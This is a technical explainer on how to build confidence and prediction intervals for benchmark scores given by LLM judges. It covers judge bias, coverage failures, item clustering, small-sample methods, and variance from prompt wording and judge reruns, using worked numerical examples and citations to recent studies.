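# Confidence and performance intervals for scores given by LLM judges

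## What an interval around a judged score claims

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output in place of a person. Evaluators use judges where a simple program cannot check the answer, as with summaries, essays and advice, where two good answers may share hardly any words. They average the judge's grades and publish the average as the model's score. That score carries error because it rests on a limited number of answers and the judge makes mistakes. The usual way to state the error is an interval, such as "66%, give or take 3 points". *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that only 46–67% reported uncertainty of any kind. Even when a paper does report an interval, the standard formula, applied to judged scores, can produce one that almost never contains the number readers care about.

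### How a judge turns answers into a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. It compared the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4 with people's votes on chatbot answers and found over 80% agreement, about the same as between people. The formats it described are still the common ones. In pointwise grading, the judge reads one question and one answer and gives a grade. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer, a solution known to be right. This helps most where the judge might misjudge whether an answer is correct. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

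The judge works from a prompt, and the part of the prompt that says what earns a good grade is the rubric. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning first and the number last. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, used a simpler binary scale. They gave their judges a question, a model's answer and the verified solution, and asked only whether the answer was correct. Rewording the instructions can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same, so *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines "the judge" as the model together with its prompt, which means that editing the rubric creates a different judge.

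The average is a pass rate for binary grades, a mean grade for graded scales, and a win rate for pairwise verdicts. Comparing every pair of models becomes impractical when there are many, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pairwise judges can also have position bias, meaning they favor an answer because it comes first (or second). When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. Pointwise grades, which score one answer at a time, avoid this bias but are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. The pass rate is the easiest case to follow, and most of the reasoning below also applies to the other two.

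### What the 66% is an estimate of

Suppose a judge passes 660 of 1,000 answers. Anyone who puts an interval around the 66% must first choose a target quantity, the number the interval is meant to contain. There are several candidates, and people who report scores seldom say which one they chose.

The narrowest claim is about the judge's average score on these particular items, where an item is one question or task in the test. This average has little uncertainty because the evaluator has already seen every item. It would change only if the model answered again or the judge graded again.

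More often the evaluator wants the judge's average over every question of this kind that the test might have included. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large unseen population, and the ordinary confidence interval relies on that assumption. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST (2026), makes the same distinction for tests in general. It calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds error, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

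This distinction explains why two apparently conflicting criticisms are both right. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, criticises AI-agent benchmarks such as MLE-bench and PaperBench for intervals that reflect only repeated runs on the same tasks, and advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. NIST finds the ordinary interval too wide for benchmark accuracy. A narrow interval from reruns can fairly describe the model's performance on those tasks, but it is too narrow to describe the model's ability.

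The remaining candidate, and the only one that involves people, is the average score they would give the model's answers. Most readers take "the model is right 66% of the time" to mean this average. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the raw score estimates the probability that the judge passes an answer, which equals the true accuracy only by luck or with a perfect judge. The same is true of win rates. Estimating the human average from the judge's average requires people's grades of the same outputs, and these are rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly checked it against people.

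### Standard error, coverage and bias

Most of the terms can be defined with a thought experiment. An evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large pool, collects the model's answers, runs the judge on them and records the pass rate. The evaluator then repeats this thousands of times, with 1,000 new questions each time. The pass rates will differ a little, for example 66.4%, 64.9% and 67.2%. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean. The standard error is the square root of the variance. It is measured in percentage points and is roughly how far a typical pass rate is from the mean.

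Nobody repeats a test thousands of times, but a single run is enough to estimate the standard error. For a pass rate p from n independently drawn questions, Miller gives the formula

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a graded scale, the standard error is the standard deviation of the grades divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed average, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre.

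Coverage is the share of intervals, over all those imagined repetitions, that contain the target quantity. A single interval either contains the target or doesn't, so the "95%" describes how often the method succeeds over many uses. That label is misleading if the method's actual coverage is 60%.

Bias is the gap between the mean of all those pass rates and the target quantity. It comes from errors that tend in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded repeats of the answers' own lists, and the padding misled two of the three judges tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, in 91% of cases. Those two judges would have scored a test full of padded answers too high on every repetition.

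More data reduces the variance but not the bias. The standard error measures only the variance, so a 95% interval contains the target about 95% of the time only if the bias is small relative to the standard error. The bias depends on the target: the judged pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average on all such items, but as an estimate of the human average it is biased by however much the judge's mistakes shift it.

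### An average and a single output

A confidence interval for an average score gives very little information about the score of any one answer. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers from 1 to 10, and the grades have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 5.9 to 6.1, but an interval with a 95% chance of containing the next answer's grade would have to run from about 3 to 9. Grading another 100,000 answers would shrink the first interval almost to a point but leave the second about as wide as before. The difference is even clearer with binary grades, where the average can be 66% but no single answer can score that.

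The wide kind of interval is a prediction interval, here called a performance interval because it predicts how well one output performs. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan et al., 2025) defines the task as taking a model's input and output and returning an estimate of the output's score, with a range that contains the actual score with a stated probability, say 95%. An estimate of 0.8 with a range of 0.79 to 0.81 would justify using the output as it is, while a much wider range might be a reason to have a person read it first. The range can be wider for some outputs than for others, and a confidence interval for the mean can't show that difference.

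### An interval that misses

A worked example shows the size of the problem, using settings from a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). A judge alone grades a model's answers to 1,000 questions, the test set. Another 200 answers, the calibration set, get both a judge's grade and a human label, so the score can be corrected for the judge's measured error rates. The ordinary interval does not account for those error rates. People would call 60% of the model's answers correct, and the example treats their labels as the truth. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of the incorrect ones (a specificity of 0.7).

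So of 1,000 answers, about 600 are correct and the judge passes 540 of them. About 400 are incorrect and it passes 120 of those as well. The total is 660:

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The judge wrongly fails 60 answers and wrongly passes 120. These errors partly cancel, leaving an upward bias of 6 points. The standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000), or 1.5 points, so the ordinary 95% interval runs from 63.1% to 68.9% and excludes the true accuracy of 60%.

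This is no unlucky draw. Calculating the coverage for different sizes of test set shows what happens as the judged answers pile up:

| Judged answers | Standard error | 95% interval at a 66% pass rate | Share of intervals that contain the true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 56.7% to 75.3% | about 77% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 63.1% to 68.9% | about 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 65.1% to 66.9% | practically none |

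With 100 answers, the interval usually contains the true score, but only because it is wide. With 10,000, it narrows around 66%, which is the judge's average score rather than the true one. Meng (2018) describes this problem in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Meng was writing about polling, where the bias came from who responded rather than from wrong grades. About 2.3 million self-reported voting preferences from the 2016 US election were as accurate as a true random sample of about 400. The same calculation applies to a judge. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it can't fall below 0.06², or 0.0036, however many answers the judge grades. A random sample of 67 human-labelled answers has about the same error. Its interval would extend more than 11 points to either side, but it would contain the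 true score at close to the stated confidence level.

The direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. The judge tends to overrate weak models because they give it more incorrect answers to pass by mistake, and to underrate strong models because they give it more correct answers to fail. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake balance at a true accuracy of 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a judged score of 84%. Lee and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100%, and the uncorrected interval had near-zero coverage at all but a few of them.

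Coverage is just as uneven with real judges. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) split human-labelled data at random 1,000 times and checked how often the uncorrected 90% interval contained the true value. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, coverage was near-perfect with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 0% with GPT-4o mini, a difference that a reader could not have detected from the intervals alone.

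A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gets 82% of these verdicts right, but some judges do better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, ten recent models given the verified solution, averaged 96.5% on 600 question-answer pairs. This figure may be a little high, since for 553 of the pairs the "true" label was the near-unanimous vote of the judges themselves. Even a 3.5% error rate can make the interval miss the true score. If every error is a wrongly passed answer, the score comes out 3.5 points too high, and the interval from 1,000 answers extends only about 3 points to either side. The judge models varied much more in their mix of errors than in their number of errors, and the share that were wrong passes differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. High judge accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the interval is reliable.

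### Where the error comes from

Messing groups the noise from items, prompts, judges and reruns under the name "total evaluation error", and keeps it apart from the question of whether the judge is correct, which takes human labels or known answers to settle. With that question added, the sources are:

- Items: another draw of questions would be easier or harder.
- Sampled answers: the model may answer the same question differently on a second try.
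- Task prompt: a different wording of the task changes the answers.
- Judge reruns: the same judge with the same prompt may grade the same answer differently.
- Judge prompt: a reworded rubric can turn a pass into a fail.
- Choice of judge: another judge model may be stricter, or stricter only towards some of the models it grades.
- Systematic judge error: the judge's grades lean away from people's in a consistent direction.
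- Human labels: people slip, and experts can read the same item differently, as *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) points out.

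## Error from the test items, the sampled answers and the task prompt

In the worked example, a judge that never made a mistake would pass about 600 of the 1,000 answers instead of 660, which would remove the 6-point bias. The test items, the sampled answers and the task prompt would still add error. Adding questions reduces the error from the items and the answers, but not the error from the task prompt.

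Miller gave the basic formulas for the error from test questions and sampled answers. Later papers have mostly kept these formulas, measured how large their terms are in practice, and found that the formulas become unreliable when a test has few questions or few independent groups of questions.

### The standard error and its two parts

The standard error formula for a pass rate takes only a few lines to derive. Let s be the score on one question, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the chance of a pass. The variance of a sum of independent scores is the sum of their variances, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². So

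Var(mean) = n × Var(s) / n² = Var(s) / n.

If a question's score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When p is 60%, the variance is 0.24, so the standard error over 1,000 questions is 1.55 percentage points and the 95% interval is 57.0% to 63.0%.

Part of that 0.24 comes from the questions and part from the model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might answer a given question correctly seven times out of ten. Write x for the model's chance of passing a particular question. The law of total variance splits the variance of a score into

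Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)],

where E means the average over questions. Var(x) is the item variance, which is large when some questions are much harder than others. E[x(1 − x)] is the answer variance, which comes from the model's luck on each question. If the model answers every question K times and the evaluator averages the K grades, only the answer variance shrinks:

Var(mean) = Var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/(nK).

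Miller calculates this for questions whose values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an item variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on real benchmarks x usually follows a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. The model nearly always passes many of the questions and nearly always fails many others. Under that curve the two variances are equal. For the model with 60% accuracy each is 0.12, and the standard error falls from 1.55 points with one answer per question to 1.34 with two and 1.22 with four. More answers per question can never bring it below 1.10. Asking 2,000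 questions once each would also bring it to 1.10, so adding new questions is better than repeating old ones as long as new ones are available. Messing simulated this choice on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan with the same budget that added new questions first and new prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

Counting each repeated answer as a separate observation makes the standard error too small. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions produce 10,000 grades, and using n = 10,000 in the formula gives a standard error of 0.49 points. The correct figure is 1.15, because ten answers to the same question are not independent draws. Miller recommends averaging the grades for each question first, then computing the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

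Miller advises against removing the answer variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true/false question correctly is always right, and one with a 40% chance is always wrong. In the evenly spread example, this raises the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer stays the same, but averaging repeated answers to each item can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are instead spread evenly from one third to 1. Wang found the same shift from answer noise to item noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

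Messing criticises intervals computed only from reruns. They capture only the answer variance, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate even of that. Wang compared two ways of estimating this variance from the same grades, using 100 coin-flip questions and five runs. The estimate based on the five run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate computed question by question.

### Questions that come in groups

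The derivation assumed independent questions. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all of its questions together. The clustered standard error allows for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies their distances from the overall mean and adds the products to the ordinary variance:

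SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions that share a group and s̄ is the mean score. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products cancel on average and nothing changes. If they are identical, each group counts as a single question.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The standard error hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

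For groups of equal size there is a shortcut from survey sampling, the design effect. With m questions per group and a correlation ρ between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the 1,000 questions covered 200 passages, with five questions on each, and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 2.2. The standard error would rise from 1.55 to 2.3 points, and the test would be about as precise as one with 455 independent questions.

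Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of having fewer groups, using GSM-Symbolic, a test with many variants of each school mathematics problem, generated from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

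Clustered methods also do poorly here, because ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates differ. The cluster bootstrap, a common clustered method, draws whole groups at random from the data, with repeats, and recomputes the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Its coverage was 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, its coverage was zero when all 40 sampled tasks came from one repository, because there was only one group to draw.

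Qiu takes ρ from other data. Pilot results on 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, which widens the ordinary interval for the ten-template test by a factor of 2.77. With intervals widened this way, coverage on the concentrated tests returned to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough for planning. They gave a ρ of only about 0.04, yet 40 tasks from two repositories gave no more precision than about 26 tasks drawn at random.

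Groups of items add sampling error only if a new version of the test would replace them, as it would passages or templates, so a high ρ does not always call for a wider interval. Qiu also grouped MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by subject and difficulty. The ordinary interval's coverage was 58% when each draw took only some of those groups and 99% when every draw kept the same mix.

### Two models on the same questions

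Most scores are used for comparisons, and a comparison can be much more precise than either score. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both pass 480, A alone passes another 120, B alone passes another 90, and both fail the remaining 310. A scores 60% and B scores 57%, a difference of 3 points.

Treating the scores as unrelated means adding their variances, 0.2400 and 0.2451. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3, so the models might be equal. But the scores are related, because the two models tend to find the same questions hard. The variance of the difference on a single question is

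Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is the share of questions that both models pass minus the share expected if their results were unrelated: 0.48 − 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.138. Including it in the analysis of the same data lowers the variance to 0.2091 and the standard error to 1.45 points. The interval becomes 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero. This analysis requires the grades for each question, which many reports leave out. With a real judge, it also requires that the judge's mistakes favour neither model, a condition that often fails.

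The paired standard error of 1.45 points is close to the 1.55 points for A alone. Wang found this to be typical, so readers who have only the published scores can use the standard error of one model as a rule-of-thumb estimate of the standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy.

Pairing cancels shared item difficulty but not the random variation in each model's answers, so repeated answers help more when the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models near 50% accuracy at 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain depends on answer noise exceeding item noise in the paired difference. Wang found this on most tests at ordinary temperatures, but all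 the tests were scored only for correctness, and the analysis did not adjust for grouped questions.

A test planned around these thresholds would have too few questions, because a real difference equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. Under Miller's assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

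### When the benchmark is small

The 1.96 multiplier relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages approach a bell curve as n grows. The match is close only when n is large, and expert-written tests often have fewer than 100 questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated such tests with known true accuracies. The usual 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

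For example, suppose a model passes 28 of 30 questions. The estimated standard error is √(0.933 × 0.067 / 30), or 4.6 points, and the normal interval runs from 84.4% to 102.3%. The upper end is obviously impossible, but the more serious fault is that the lower end is too high. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would pass at least 28 of 30 questions about 4% of the time, and a 95% interval should rule out an accuracy that low only if the chance were below 2.5%. The interval excludes 80% because the formula uses the standard error for an accuracy of 93.3%, whereas the standard error at 80% is 7.3 points.

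The Wilson interval fixes this. It contains every accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, where the standard error is calculated from θ itself as √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Standard software includes the formula for its two ends. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates it on the results. After 28 passes and 2 fails, the updated distribution is Beta(29, 3), and the interval is its middle 95%. The ordinary bootstrap draws 30 grades from the observed 30, with repeats allowed, thousands of times.

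| Method | 28 of 30 passed | 30 of 30 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.4% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 83.3% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 77.9% to 99.2% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 78.6% to 98.0% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The bootstrap does no better than the normal interval because it only resamples grades that the evaluator already has. If all 30 grades are passes, every resample is also 30 passes, so the interval has zero width, as if the pass rate were known exactly.

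Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and regard Clopper–Pearson intervals as safe but wider than necessary. Their main simulations favor the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. With other distributions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal interval's. The Bayesian method's main advantage is on small tests with grouped questions. There they found no ready-made equivalent of Wilson's formula, and intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true accuracy too rarely. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage.

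They decline to name a sample size above which the normal interval is safe. Using the Wilson interval at every sample size has no drawback, because the two agree to within a tenth of a percentage point for 600 passes out of 1,000.

### The wording of the task prompt

A test usually puts every question in the same template, a few lines of instructions on the task and the answer format. Another evaluator would have written those instructions differently. If the claim is about the model's ability rather than its behaviour under one template, the template is a sampled facet, just as the questions are.

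With n questions, V templates and K answers to each combination, the variance of the mean is

Var(mean) = σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(nV) + σ²(answer)/(nVK).

This simplifies the formula that Messing uses to project the error of a planned test. The prompt term, σ²(prompt), measures how much a template raises or lowers scores across the whole test. The interaction term, σ²(item × prompt), measures how much a template raises scores on some questions and lowers them on others. The number of questions, n, divides every term except σ²(prompt)/V, so with a single template that term equals σ²(prompt) however long the test is.

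The size of the error from rewording the task prompt depends on what counts as a rewording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 paraphrased prompt templates and had an LLM judge grade the answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of a model's score across templates was between about 0.4 and 2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the 2-point figure, which fell to 0.5 with a different judge, so part of the variation came from the judge. Older scoring methods made the variation look much larger. When Gemma 2 was scored by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 with the judge.

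Single questions were much less stable than the averages. People checked some of the answers, and for 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, it was 48%. Most of these changes offset one another, so they belong to the interaction term, which does shrink as questions are added. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of the score variance of most open-weight models to changes in the prompt. That figure includes every change of outcome on a question, and the prompt changes include typos and stray punctuation, so it is weak evidence about σ²(prompt). The paper's results for paraphrasing alone are more relevant. In the worst of three styles of paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.4 points over six tests, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7.

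Messing's four templates for MMLU gave scores from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the mean. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the template because it changed the answer format. Any estimate of prompt variance depends on such decisions about which templates to include.

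The variance from the task prompt may be larger for the open-ended tasks that most need a judge. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice among ten prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of single answers, and variation among repeated answers to the same prompt explained 11%. Those prompts used different strategies, though, rather than paraphrasing one instruction. For agents, Messing treats the harness (the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the model runs) as part of the prompt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the harness effects specific to individual models had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

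Even a modest prompt effect soon dominates a long test. The table takes the model with 60% accuracy and assumes a standard deviation of 1 point across templates:

| Questions | Standard error, ignoring the prompt | One template | Four templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.55 points | 1.84 points | 1.63 points |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 1.11 points | 0.70 points |
| 100,000 | 0.15 points | 1.01 points | 0.52 points |

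The last column needs no extra answers, because the evaluator can assign each question at random to one of the four templates. A test with only one template cannot be used to estimate σ²(prompt), so its interval must either use a value from another source or apply only to the model's performance with that template. Four templates give only a rough estimate, so when the prompt term is much larger than the others, the multiplier for a 95% interval based on four template averages is about 3.2 instead of 1.96.

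## Error from rerunning or rewording the judge

Suppose the evaluator reruns the judge on the same 1,000 answers from the worked example. Some verdicts flip between pass and fail, and the pass rate might move from 66.0% to 66.4%. If the evaluator also rewords the judge's prompt, the pass rate might move to 63%. Both changes are judge error, but the ordinary standard error already includes the random flips and not the shift from the new prompt.

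### Noise that the standard error already includes

Let q be the chance that the judge passes a particular answer, over many reruns with the same prompt. The variance of a single verdict then splits in the same way as it did for repeated answers:

Var(verdict) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

Var(q) is the variance between answers, and E[q(1 − q)] is the rerun variance, which comes from the judge's inconsistency. They add up to the variance of the 1,000 verdicts, 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, so the standard error of 1.5 points covers both.

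The judge in the worked example passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A perfectly repeatable judge with these rates would fail the same 60 correct answers and pass the same 120 incorrect ones on every run. A random judge would have a 90% chance of passing each correct answer and a 30% chance of passing each incorrect one, with a fresh draw on every run. The rerun variance is zero for the repeatable judge and 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.138 for the random one, but the total variance is 0.2244 for both, so both have a standard error of 1.5 points. An evaluator who measured the random judge's inconsistency and added it to that total would count it twice and report a standard error of 1.9 points.

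Reruns reduce the standard error only for the random judge. Averaging a very large number of verdicts per answer would lower its standard error to 0.93 points, while the repeatable judge's would stay at 1.5. Both pass rates would stay at the wrong value of 66%, so reruns could at most narrow the interval around it.

Real judges are usually closer to the repeatable one. The simplest measure of repeatability is the disagreement rate d, the share of answers on which two runs differ. If a judge passes an answer with probability q, two verdicts on that answer differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single verdict, so the rerun variance is d/2. If two runs disagree on 5% of answers, the rerun variance is 0.025, about 11% of the total, and averaging unlimited reruns would lower the standard error only from 1.50 to 1.41 points.

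In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much rerun noise adds to an interval that already accounts for the choice of items. Four judges each ranked ten models ten times on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts on which the judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. Ayyagari then counted how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ranking were unresolved, meaning the two models' scores were too close to tell which was better. Resampling only the prompts left five to seven pairs unresolved, depending on the judge, and resampling only the judge runs left three or four. Resampling both, which is what an ordinary paired interval from a single run reflects, left one more pair unresolved than resampling only the prompts for one judge, and no more for the other three. Independent errors add as squares, so a small error adds little to a large one.

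Rerun noise needs a separate calculation when a claim covers only the answers that were scored, because there is then no sampling error from the choice of answers. The standard error of the score is √(d/(2n)), where n is the number of answers and d is the share on which two runs of the judge disagree. With 5% disagreement over 1,000 answers, it is 0.5 percentage points.

### Error that all the grades share

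A stricter prompt can lower the grades of all 1,000 answers. If every grade falls by the same amount, each grade stays the same distance from the mean, so the sample variance does not reflect the shift.

Suppose the evaluator writes W judge prompts and has the judge grade every answer R times with each. With one answer per question and one task prompt, the variance of the mean grade is

Var(mean) = [σ²(item) + σ²(item × judge prompt)/W + σ²(rerun)/(WR)] / n + σ²(judge prompt)/W + σ²(version).

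The terms in square brackets cover variation that is independent from item to item. The σ²(item) term covers all the variation between answers, including chance variation in the answering model's output. The two judge-prompt terms work like the two task-prompt terms. The terms outside the brackets cover shifts that affect all the grades together. One of these, σ²(version), covers shifts due to the model version behind the judge's name, and it applies if the claim is meant to hold for later versions of the judge too.

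If the evaluator averages each item's grades before computing the standard error, the result estimates only the bracketed part divided by n. More reruns reduce only the rerun term, while more judge prompts reduce every term except the item and version terms.

The table shows the effect for the worked example, assuming two runs disagree on 5% of answers, the interaction variance is 0.015, the averages under different judge prompts have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the claim is about a single version.

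| Design | Judge calls | Standard error, ignoring the shared shift | Standard error, including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one grade per answer | 1,000 | 1.50 points | 1.80 points |
| One prompt, four grades per answer | 4,000 | 1.43 points | 1.75 points |
| Four prompts, each grading a random quarter of the answers | 1,000 | 1.50 points | 1.58 points |
| Four prompts, each grading every answer | 4,000 | 1.39 points | 1.48 points |

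Splitting the answers among four prompts lowers the error more than making 3,000 extra calls with the same prompt would, but it doesn't reduce mistakes that the judge makes under all four. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the measured error.

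When two models are compared, a shift caused by the judge prompt cancels only if it affects both models' scores equally. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges grade plans for using software tools and measured how closely the grades matched those of a scoring program. Their prompt for grading without a reference solution set a default grade of 1, which gave the weakest models too much credit. Changing the default to 0.5 improved the match by 5.6 percentage points on hard tasks for the weakest model's plans, but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest models' plans.

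### One judge, rerun and reworded

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured both kinds of error on the same answers. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, which were nearly even in a published comparison, on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The judge, GPT-4.1, graded each pair of answers in both orders on a five-point scale, and the average of the two grades determined whether the prompt counted as a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke ran the default setup three times in one day, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 means the models are even.

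On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs, but the score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. If each of those 105 changes were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 10, the square root of 105, so a difference of 7 is consistent with independent noise. An evaluator can make this check on any two runs, and a lopsided count, such as 80 against 25, would suggest that something had shifted grades in the same direction.

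A one-point change can still move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored against 27 other models with Arena-Hard's own method.

Asking for the verdict label only, with no reasoning before it, lowered the score by 4.09 points, with an interval from 2.47 to 5.68. It changed 41.6% of the outcomes, mostly into ties, whose share rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Two runs of the label-only setup disagreed on just 5.6% of prompts, while the default's disagreement rate was nearly four times as high. Rerunning either setup alone would not have revealed the gap between their scores. Yorke had almost no known correct verdicts to compare with, so the study can't show which score is closer to the truth. The label-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and to correct mistakes, so the 4.09-point drop reflects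 all of these changes together.

Other rewordings had much less effect on the average. Criteria that put accuracy first changed the score by −0.49 points, with an interval that includes zero, although 26.9% of outcomes changed. Yorke tested eight setups, combining two sets of criteria, two output formats and an optional sentence describing the task as coding assistance. The eight average scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The standard deviation is 0.4 points among the four setups in which the judge reasons first, about what rerun noise alone would produce in averages of two runs. The estimate of σ²(judge prompt) therefore depends heavily on whether a label-only prompt counts as an acceptable alternative, much as the task-prompt variance depended on which templates were included.

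To estimate σ²(judge prompt), an evaluator can grade the same answers with several prompts and take the variance of the prompt averages. Part of that variance is noise, so the evaluator subtracts

[σ²(item × judge prompt) + σ²(rerun)/R] / n.

The item variance cancels because every prompt grades the same answers. With only a few prompts, the estimate is rough and can be zero even when the prompts really differ.

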